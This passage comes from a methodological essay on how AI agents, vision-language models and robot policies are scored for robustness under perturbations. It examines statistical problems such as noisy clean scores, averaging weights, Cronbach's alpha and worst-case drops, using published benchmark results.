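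Even the claim about tasks needs care, because harmless perturbations could produce similar correlations. Suppose none of the twelve edits had any effect, so each perturbed run was just another attempt at the task. Of two tasks that an agent passed in its clean run, one may be easy and the other a lucky success. The lucky one will then tend to fail under all twelve families. Adjusting for one clean run removes only part of this difference in difficulty. If any two attempts correlate at r across tasks, the partial correlation between two attempts after adjusting for a third is

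(r − r²)/(1 − r²) = r/(1 + r).

Vidgen and colleagues ran every task eight times, so we can estimate r. Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0% of the tasks on an average run, 36.7% at least once and 13.4% all eight times. These figures imply an r of 0.64 to 0.84 and a partial correlation of 0.39 to 0.46. The average over the 66 pairs of families is 0.40.

The close match is partly luck, since the models, tasks and scoring differ between the two studies. But the twelve families could correlate at about 0.4 just because some tasks are harder than others. Several clean runs per task would measure difficulty better and remove more of its effect. Difficulty should affect all pairs of families about equally, so it doesn't readily explain why pairs that share a source correlate slightly more.

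### Ten models in two environments

The study's overall results are more useful for comparing models. They give each model's average over the twelve families on both benchmarks, so each model has two aggregate robustness scores below, one relative drop per benchmark.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean score | APEX-Agents, relative drop (%) | Toolathlon, clean score | Toolathlon, relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
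| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 5.7 | 34.0 | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 15.8 | 32.0 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 4.4 | 32.0 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 23.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 2.5 | 32.0 | 28.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 14.1 | 24.0 | 31.7 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 15.5 | 16.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 43.1 | 12.0 | 40.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 27.4 | 16.0 | 55.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 40.5 | 24.0 | 22.1 |

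The rank correlation between models' relative drops on APEX-Agents and Toolathlon is 0.05. Kimi-K3 has the smallest drop on APEX-Agents (2.5%) but the sixth smallest on Toolathlon (28.1%). GPT-5.6-Sol (third and second) and Qwen3.8-Max (ninth and eighth) rank similarly on both. Taken at face value, the correlation means that a robustness score from one environment is almost useless for ranking models in the other, even though both scores cover the same twelve families.

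With ten models, however, the interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7. The result also depends on the measure, as the rank correlation is −0.41 for drops in points.

On Toolathlon, the two measures differ because the drops in points are all similar, between 3.7 and 9.0, while the clean scores vary widely. Ranking by relative drop, which is the drop in points divided by the clean score, is therefore mostly ranking by clean score. The rank correlation between relative drop and clean score is −0.77, compared with 0.13 on APEX-Agents.

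The clean scores are also noisy. Toolathlon tasks are pass-or-fail, so with 25 tasks, each success adds 4 points. Qwen3.8-Max passed three tasks in its clean run. Its relative drop would be 11% if it had passed two and 56% if it had passed four, a range that covers every value in the column.

Repeated runs by Vidgen and colleagues suggest that a clean score on 25 APEX-Agents tasks has a standard error of 3 to 5 points from chance alone. The drops of Kimi-K3 (1.0 points), DeepSeek-V4-Pro (3.7) and GPT-5.6-Sol (4.9) are all about that size or smaller, so their order at the top of the ranking means little. Partial credit on this benchmark may reduce the noise somewhat. Noise weakens measured correlations, so the measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a fairly strong link between robustness in the two environments.

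The largest drop on APEX-Agents is too big to be noise, but it is hard to reconcile with the number of failures the researchers examined. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 41 points over 300 perturbed runs, the equivalent of 123 full successes. Yet when the researchers examined all cases in which this model passed the clean task and failed the perturbed one, only ten came from APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon the figures match, since a loss of 6.6 points is about 20 runs and they examined 20. Partial credit or unscored runs may explain some of the gap on APEX-Agents. Without this model, the rank correlation between environments rises from 0.05 to 0.23.

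Some of the disagreement between environments is probably real, because different families cause the largest drops in each. Among the five models with separate results for each family, faulty procedures and redundant information hurt most on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, missing information in the user's request hurt far more than any other family. Toolathlon's requests are often vague to begin with, as *The Tool Decathlon* explains, so removing more from them may leave agents with too little to work from. An average that weights all twelve families equally hides this difference.

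General capability is also a weak predictor of robustness. The study compares robustness with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The rank correlation between a higher index and a smaller relative drop is 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon, and neither is statistically significant.

Scores on the perturbed tasks themselves agree better between environments, with a rank correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.42 for clean scores. These correlations are also imprecise, but a buyer who wants an agent that copes with faulty information would do better to compare agents on perturbed scores than on relative drops.

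### Repeated runs and a ceiling

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reduced the noise by running each unaltered task five times. They tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. For each of three perturbation families, they divided accuracy under perturbation by clean accuracy and capped the result at 1:

- failures of tools and infrastructure, such as timeouts, injected with a probability of 20%
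- changes in the format of tools and data, such as renamed or reordered fields
- five paraphrases of each task's instructions

The robustness score is the average of the three ratios. Most models were near the maximum for tool failures and format changes, while paraphrase robustness varied substantially. Differences in the score therefore come mostly from paraphrases, but averaging shrinks those differences to a third of their size. A model with ratios of 1, 1 and 0.7 would score 0.9, which could falsely reassure a user whose customers phrase the same request in many ways.

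Scores near a ceiling also provide little evidence about correlation, because models hardly differ there. More severe tool failures might separate the models, and the resulting ranking might or might not match the one for paraphrases. The cap biases scores slightly downward. If a model lost nothing but its measured ratio varied by 5 percentage points from test to test, capping would lower its average from 1 to 0.98.

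Rabanser and colleagues recommend that users check the individual measures that matter for their application. They also argue against single-run evaluation, since a user can't tell from one success whether the agent will succeed on the same task tomorrow.

### Steady progress towards a wrong answer

The choice of outcome measure can change the verdict even when the models, tasks and perturbations stay the same. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, split 620 scientific problems into tasks of 3 to 13 dependent steps and tested eight models under 13 perturbations, running each condition three times. They measured four outcomes:

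- task accuracy: whether the final answer is correct and the process valid
- information correctness: the share of steps that use correct facts and values
- task progression: the share of steps that complete their part of the task
- reasoning validity: the share of steps with a correct result and sound reasoning

The last three cover only the steps from the perturbation onward. The table shows the average drops in percentage points for five of the perturbations.

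| Perturbation | Task accuracy | Information correctness | Task progression | Reasoning validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered data or statistics | 44.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Correlation presented as causation | 66.7 | 13.7 | 55.1 | 28.7 |
| Pressure from a supposed authority | 53.4 | 34.7 | 30.1 | 51.4 |
| Conflicting sources | 5.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Different scientific terminology | 5.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

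Altered data was one of the most harmful perturbations in the study when measured by task accuracy, which fell by 34 to 53 points depending on the model. It barely affected task progression, which fell by less than 4 points.

An example from the paper shows how both can be true. The agent has to compare how often a type of gene variant occurs in two groups, and the perturbation changes the label of one row in the data. The agent filters the rows, counts them and calculates the frequencies as instructed, but in a group of six it counts one variant instead of two. It therefore reports a difference of 6.1 percentage points instead of 22.8.

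Part of the gap between the measures comes from how they are calculated. One bad step in ten lowers a task's score by 10 points on a measure that averages over steps, but it can reduce the task's final accuracy to zero. Some of the accuracy drop may also reflect lost information, because no agent could recover the original answer unless another entry in the row reveals the change to the label.

The outcome measure also changes which models look robust. Across the four perturbations of evidence (false premises, wrong citations, altered data and conflicting sources), Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-largest average drop in task accuracy but the smallest in task progression. The rank correlation between the two drops across all eight models is only 0.06. The progression drops are all about 2 points or less, so their order may be mostly noise.

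Success rates also leave out token use. In *AgentPerturb*, Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average for a successful perturbed run than for a successful clean one. The median hardly changed, because a few very long runs caused the increase. An agent that recovers from every fault by trial and error may look perfectly robust by success rate, even if the extra tokens make it expensive to run.

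Lyu and colleagues also provide some evidence of shared fragility across models. They group the perturbations by the stage of problem solving that they affect, and their averages for each model allow these correlations between drops in task accuracy:

| | Evidence | Reasoning | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 0.53 | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Evidence | | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Reasoning | | | 0.45 |

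The correlation between accuracy losses under evidence and reasoning perturbations is 0.89, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.98. Adjusting for clean accuracy on the evidence tasks lowers it only to 0.82. This is among the stronger signs of a common weakness in agents, although the eight models include two from each of four developers. There is no sign that the models more fragile to faulty evidence are also more fragile to pressure at the conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least accuracy to perturbations of the conclusion, and Claude Opus 5 lost the least to the other three kinds.

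## What an average hides: 133 image alterations and 22 robot disturbances

An average over those four kinds of perturbation could put either Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead, depending on how much each kind counts. Whether this is a problem depends on whether the average is meant to estimate a single trait or to predict how much accuracy a model will lose in use. These two purposes need different evidence.

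### Two reasons to average

An average drop estimates a single trait only if the drops under different perturbation families correlate across models for reasons other than a shared clean score. If they do, the weights hardly matter, because all families would rank the models alike apart from noise.

An average can also predict loss in use. Let p_f be the share of real inputs that perturbation family f affects, and suppose that no input has more than one perturbation. A model with clean accuracy C then has an expected accuracy of

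C − Σ p_f D_f,

and the sum is its expected loss. The formula applies to each model separately, so it needs no correlation between families. It does need shares that match real use. If blur and typos often occur together, the combination needs its own share and its own measured drop.

In the hypothetical example below, both models have a mean drop of 5 points across four perturbation families. The last two columns give each family's share of the perturbed inputs in two kinds of use.

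| Perturbation | Model A's drop | Model B's drop | Share at a help desk | Share in a phone app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 5 | 0 | 50% | 15% |
| Paraphrase | 5 | 0 | 35% | 15% |
| Blur | 5 | 20 | 10% | 60% |
| Misleading captions | 5 | 0 | 5% | 10% |

Model A loses 5 points on perturbed inputs in both uses. Model B loses 2 at the help desk and 12 in the phone app. Model B is better whenever blur makes up less than a quarter of the perturbed inputs, so the buyer can choose between them without knowing the exact shares. If some errors do more harm than others, the weights should account for harm as well as frequency.

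In *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024) define robustness in this second way, as expected accuracy when each image corruption occurs with its real-life probability. But their average accuracy weights all 14 corruptions equally. They also offer a combined score with adjustable weights, but these apply to five ways of summarising the errors, such as the increase at the mildest severity, and not to the corruptions. A user whose photographs are mostly blurry therefore can't give blur more weight.

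### Cronbach's alpha

Researchers sometimes defend an average with Cronbach's alpha, a common index of agreement between the parts of a test. For k families it is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − S/V),

where S is the sum of the variances of the separate drops across models, and V is the variance of their total. Unrelated drops give an alpha of 0, because V then equals S. Drops that are identical across families give an alpha of 1. Many researchers treat values above 0.8 as good.

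If all the drops have equal variance and an average correlation of r, the formula becomes

α = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.3, alpha is 0.63 for four families and 0.90 for 22. A benchmark can therefore reach a high alpha by adding tests, even if the tests agree only weakly.

A high alpha doesn't prove that the families measure a single trait either. Suppose ten image families correlate with one another at 0.6, ten text families do the same, and no image family correlates with any text family. Alpha over all 20 families is then 0.89, even though they measure two unrelated traits.

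The shared-baseline effect can produce a high alpha even if models have no general robustness trait. The correlation of 0.5 it creates between drops gives an alpha of 0.96 over 22 families. The average drop would then be a very consistent measure of the error in each model's clean score.

Alpha is still useful for judging whether an average would stay about the same if similar tests replaced the current ones. To find out how many traits the average reflects, a researcher has to look at the correlations themselves or run a component analysis like that of Djolonga and colleagues.

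### One bad setting among 133

*VLM-RobustBench* applies 49 types of image alteration, 42 of them at three severities, for a total of 133 settings. Its latest version covers 15 models from five families. Mild glass blur lowers scores on MMBench, a broad test of questions about images, by an average of about 8 points, while some resampling and warping settings lower scores by up to 34.

An earlier version of *VLM-RobustBench* gives detailed results for nine models that answer directly, without step-by-step reasoning. On MMBench, about 80% of the results at mild severity were drops of no more than one point. The paper uses two measures to show the rare large failures:

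- The worst-case drop is the largest drop over all 133 settings.
- The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. For a model with 90% clean accuracy, this means a drop of more than 9 points.

The mean drops in the table are calculated from the paper's other measures. All entries are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Mean drop | Worst-case drop | Severe-failure rate |
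|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 1.7 | 29.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 1.9 | 26.3 | 3.8 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 2.1 | 33.9 | 4.5 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 2.4 | 33.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 2.5 | 30.2 | 5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 2.7 | 29.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 2.8 | 32.1 | 8.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 3.3 | 31.7 | 8.3 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 3.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 |

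Molmo2-8B has the third-smallest mean drop but the largest worst-case drop. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.26. The severe-failure rate correlates much better with the mean drop, because both depend on many settings.

The worst setting barely affects the mean. Molmo2-8B's largest drop, 33.9 points, contributes 33.9/133, or about 0.25 points, to its mean of 2.1. Eliminating that drop would lower the mean only to about 1.9. Adding more harmless settings to the benchmark would shrink the contribution further.

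For all nine models, the worst setting on MMBench was the strongest upsampling, which enlarges the image by a factor of six. The worst-case ranking therefore compares the models on only one test. That test is irrelevant to someone who never enlarges images, but it matters far more than the other 132 to someone whose software does so before passing them to the model. Enlarging an image needn't remove any information, so it would be worth checking whether the models themselves or the software that prepares their input causes the damage.

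A worst-case drop also tends to be too high, because it is the maximum of many noisy measurements. If a model lost nothing in any of 133 settings, but each measured drop had an independent error of one point, its worst-case drop would still average about 2.6 points. The real drops here are far larger. With 869 questions, each worst-case drop has a standard error of a little under 2 points, so the gap between Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B is probably real, but the order of the models in the middle is uncertain.

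The worst-case drop also depends on how severe the tested settings are. A setting that destroyed the image would push every model towards guessing, and the worst-case drop would then mostly measure clean accuracy. Some settings in the benchmark may also change the correct answer. On average, mirroring an image, which can turn "left" into "right", lowered scores by 6.9 points, and inverting its colours, which can turn a white car black, lowered them by 10.1.

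Severity labels are also an unreliable basis for choosing a benchmark's weights. In the Qwen3-VL family, glass blur caused a drop of 7.0 points at the mildest severity but only 4.1 at the strongest. The drop shrank with at least one increase in severity in 30% of model-alteration pairs on MMBench and in 56% on MMMU-Pro, a harder test with questions from university subjects.

A small drop can also mean that a model makes little use of the image. *VLM-RobustBench* therefore computes each model's visual gain, which is its accuracy with clean images minus its accuracy with no images. Qwen3-VL-4B's visual gain is 48.2 points on MMBench but only 7.1 on MMMU-Pro. Altering the images raised its MMMU-Pro accuracy by about half a point on average. By mean drop, it is the most robust of the nine models on that benchmark, mainly because it gained so little from the images.

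### Seven robots and 22 disturbances

The unequal groups in ImageNet-C gave some kinds of robustness extra weight, and the same can happen in robot tests. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each model attempted 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, under 22 types of perturbation at three severities. Each model made 13,200 perturbed attempts and 200 clean ones, and the study measured success rate instead of accuracy.

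The perturbations fall into five domains:

- vision (10 types), such as blur, shadow and a partly covered camera
- language (4), such as typos and extra instructions that don't belong to the task
- proprioception (3), the robot's information about its own position and joints
- action (3), such as commands that arrive late
- environment (2), changes in how objects move, and extra objects on the table

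Every disturbance type has equal weight in the overall score, so vision counts for 45% of it and environment for 9%. The table compares this score with an average that gives each domain a weight of 20%, calculated from the study's domain results. Entries are percentages.

| Model | Clean success | Perturbed success, equal types | Perturbed success, equal domains | Relative drop, equal types | Relative drop, equal domains |
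|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 66.3 | 35.4 | 31.6 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 60.3 | 37.7 | 36.8 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 37.9 | 36.1 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 38.2 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 50.4 | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 47.4 | 45.7 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 44.2 | 49.8 | 44.0 |

The order by perturbed success is the same under both weightings, but the order by relative drop changes. UniVLA is especially weak in vision, where it loses 60.5% of its clean success rate, so it moves from last place to fifth when vision counts for less.

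More extreme weights would also change the ranking by success. π0.5 leads under both averages but comes fourth on vision alone. If vision problems made up more than about 65% of the disturbances and the other four domains shared the rest equally, TBD-VLA would overtake it. Chen and colleagues say users should look at the conditions relevant to their own application, since the overall score describes one particular mixture of tests.

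CogACT and AVA-VLA succeed at nearly the same rate on clean tasks (94% and 95%), but their success rates differ by 8.7 points under perturbation (58.33% and 49.67%). About 3 of those points come from one of the 22 disturbance types, which adds irrelevant clauses to the instruction. AVA-VLA succeeded in about 1% of those attempts, while CogACT still completed most of them.

OpenVLA-OFT has the same weakness, and its average success rate of 45% under language disturbances shows how misleading even a domain average can be. The model succeeds in about 60% of attempts with a paraphrased or ambiguous instruction and 62% with typos, but in only 0.3% with irrelevant clauses.

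A model with a high overall score can still fail completely in a particular setting. π0.5 has the best average, yet it failed all 200 attempts under the strongest defocus blur. Five of the models, including π0.5, had success rates of 1% or less in at least one setting. GR00T-N1.7's lowest success rate in any setting was 16.5%.

The study's results also allow us to correlate the drops in the five domains across the seven models:

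| | Language | Proprioception | Action | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Language | | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Proprioception | | | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Action | | | | 0.68 |

Cronbach's alpha for these five drops is 0.86 because the drops in four of the domains correlate with one another. This high value seems to support a single score, but it hides that the drops in vision, the domain with the most weight, are almost unrelated to those in language, proprioception and action. The data can't establish that vision is a separate trait, because with seven models the interval around its correlation of 0.02 runs from −0.74 to 0.76, and leaving out UniVLA raises the estimate to 0.43.

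The drops may be unreliable. JPEG compression at quality 90 is almost invisible, but π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT each dropped 22.5 points under it, and AVA-VLA dropped 34. AVA-VLA dropped the same 34 points under much stronger compression, at quality 20. π0.5 succeeded more often with five extra objects on the table (93%) than with one (75.5%). Clean and perturbed runs should differ only in the perturbation, but something else seems to have differed too.

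Such an offset would be included in all of a model's drops. Because it seems to vary between models by ten points or more, it would raise the correlations between domains, just as a biased clean score does. The perturbed success rates themselves are affected only if the fault lies in the perturbed runs rather than the clean ones.

Ishmam and colleagues report a similar case. The accuracy of PNP, a system that combines separate captioning and question-answering modules, falls from 64.8% on clean images to between 41.8% and 46.0% under each of the 14 corruptions, some of which hardly affect the other five models. A control run would help to explain both cases. Researchers would send unaltered inputs through the perturbation software with the strength set to zero, and any drop would come from the software or from chance.

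### Losing more and still scoring higher

A model with a larger drop can still be more accurate under perturbation than one with a smaller drop. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* compares two ways for a model to answer questions about an image. The standard way is to answer directly. With visual chain-of-thought, the model first marks the relevant part of the image, then answers using both a crop of that part and the whole image.

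The paper tested two models with both visual chain-of-thought and direct answers, on four datasets and under 12 perturbations, for 96 comparisons in total. Visual chain-of-thought had an average relative drop of 26.3%, compared with 18.6% for direct answers. Yet it was more accurate than direct answers under perturbation in 79 of the 96 comparisons.

The average relative drops are unreliable because some clean scores were very low. On scanned receipts, one model answering in the standard way got only 9% of the questions right with clean images. Warping the image raised this to 17%, a relative drop of −89%, and zoom blur lowered it to 2%, a relative drop of 78%. Averaging the accuracies first gives a steadier comparison. Over all models, datasets and perturbations, accuracy fell from 34% to 30% for direct answers and from 50% to 38% for visual chain-of-thought. Visual chain-of-thought lost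 about 11 points, compared with 4 for direct answers, but was still 8 points more accurate on the perturbed images.

The drop is more useful to a developer looking for the weak part of the system. When a perturbation made the model mark the wrong region, its final accuracy tended to fall further. The researchers then added a separate object detector to supply more crops, which improved accuracy by about 6% on average.

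*VLM-RobustBench* shows the same pattern for step-by-step reasoning in words. On MMMU-Pro, the version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason at length has a clean accuracy of 50.0% and loses 3.8 points on average. The version that answers directly has a clean accuracy of 35.2% and loses only about 0.5 points, so the reasoning version is still more than 11 points ahead after the average drop. Under the strongest upsampling, however, the reasoning version loses 23.1 points and ends at 26.9%, against 26.3% for the direct version, so its average lead is a poor guide to its lead under this alteration.

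Ishmam and colleagues call ViLT, an older and smaller model, the most robust of the six they tested. It has the smallest relative drop, 7.8% against 9.2% for LLaVA-13B. But LLaVA-13B is more accurate under all 14 corruptions, averaging 72.5% against 65.7%, so it is the better choice for someone with no other constraints. Part of their combined score divides the increase in errors by the number of errors on clean images, which penalises accurate models. A 5-point rise in the error rate is a 25% increase for a model that starts at 20%, but a 17% increase for one that starts at 29%.

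A large drop in accuracy can matter to users even when the model is still more accurate under perturbation than the alternative. A clinic that tested a model on sharp scans may rely on it just as much when the scans are blurred. If the clinic expects 95% accuracy and gets 75%, staff may check too few answers, even if the model is still more accurate than a competing one that would have fallen from 75% to 74%.

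### What to report with a robustness score

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting clean and perturbed success together, then the relative result, the profile by domain and perturbation, and the effect of severity. That covers much of what a reader needs, but the cases above call for a few additions. A full report would include:

- **Clean accuracy and accuracy under perturbation**, both from the same software, with a control run at zero strength. Readers can calculate either kind of drop from these.
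- **A profile by family**, with separate results for individual perturbations when they differ as much as OpenVLA-OFT's language results do.
- **The worst case**, including the name and severity of the perturbation that caused it, and the share of settings above a stated threshold.
- **The weights as numbers**, and the ranking under at least one other plausible set. If the average is meant to predict loss in use, the report should explain where the frequencies come from.
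- **Intervals** for the drops and for the differences between models. Attempts at the same task, or questions about the same image, should stay together when researchers resample the data.
- **The correlation matrix** of drops across models, with the number of models and lineages. The two drops in each correlation should come from separate clean runs or separate halves of the questions.

A matrix for 133 settings would be unreadable, so it should group them. A developer with only one model can't compute correlations across models. In that case, the profile and the weights are enough to estimate loss in use, but they don't support the claim that the average measures a trait.

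For the two leading models in *LIBERO-MOR*, the core of such a report fits in a small table. Entries are success rates in percent.

| | π0.5 | TBD-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.0 | 95.5 |
| Vision | 56.2 | 60.9 |
| Language | 66.7 | 53.2 |
| Proprioception | 64.7 | 49.7 |
| Action | 67.6 | 62.8 |
| Environment | 76.4 | 75.1 |
| Average, 20% per domain | 66.3 | 60.3 |
| Worst setting | 0.0 (strongest defocus blur) | 0.5 (no proprioception) |

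A buyer with a poor camera and reliable position sensors would have reason to prefer TBD-VLA, despite its lower average. The table lacks confidence intervals. With 200 attempts, the clean rates are uncertain by about ±2 to 3 points, so the two models are effectively tied on clean tasks. Calculating intervals for the perturbed rates would require the results for each task, because thousands of attempts at only 40 tasks provide less information than the same number of independent attempts.
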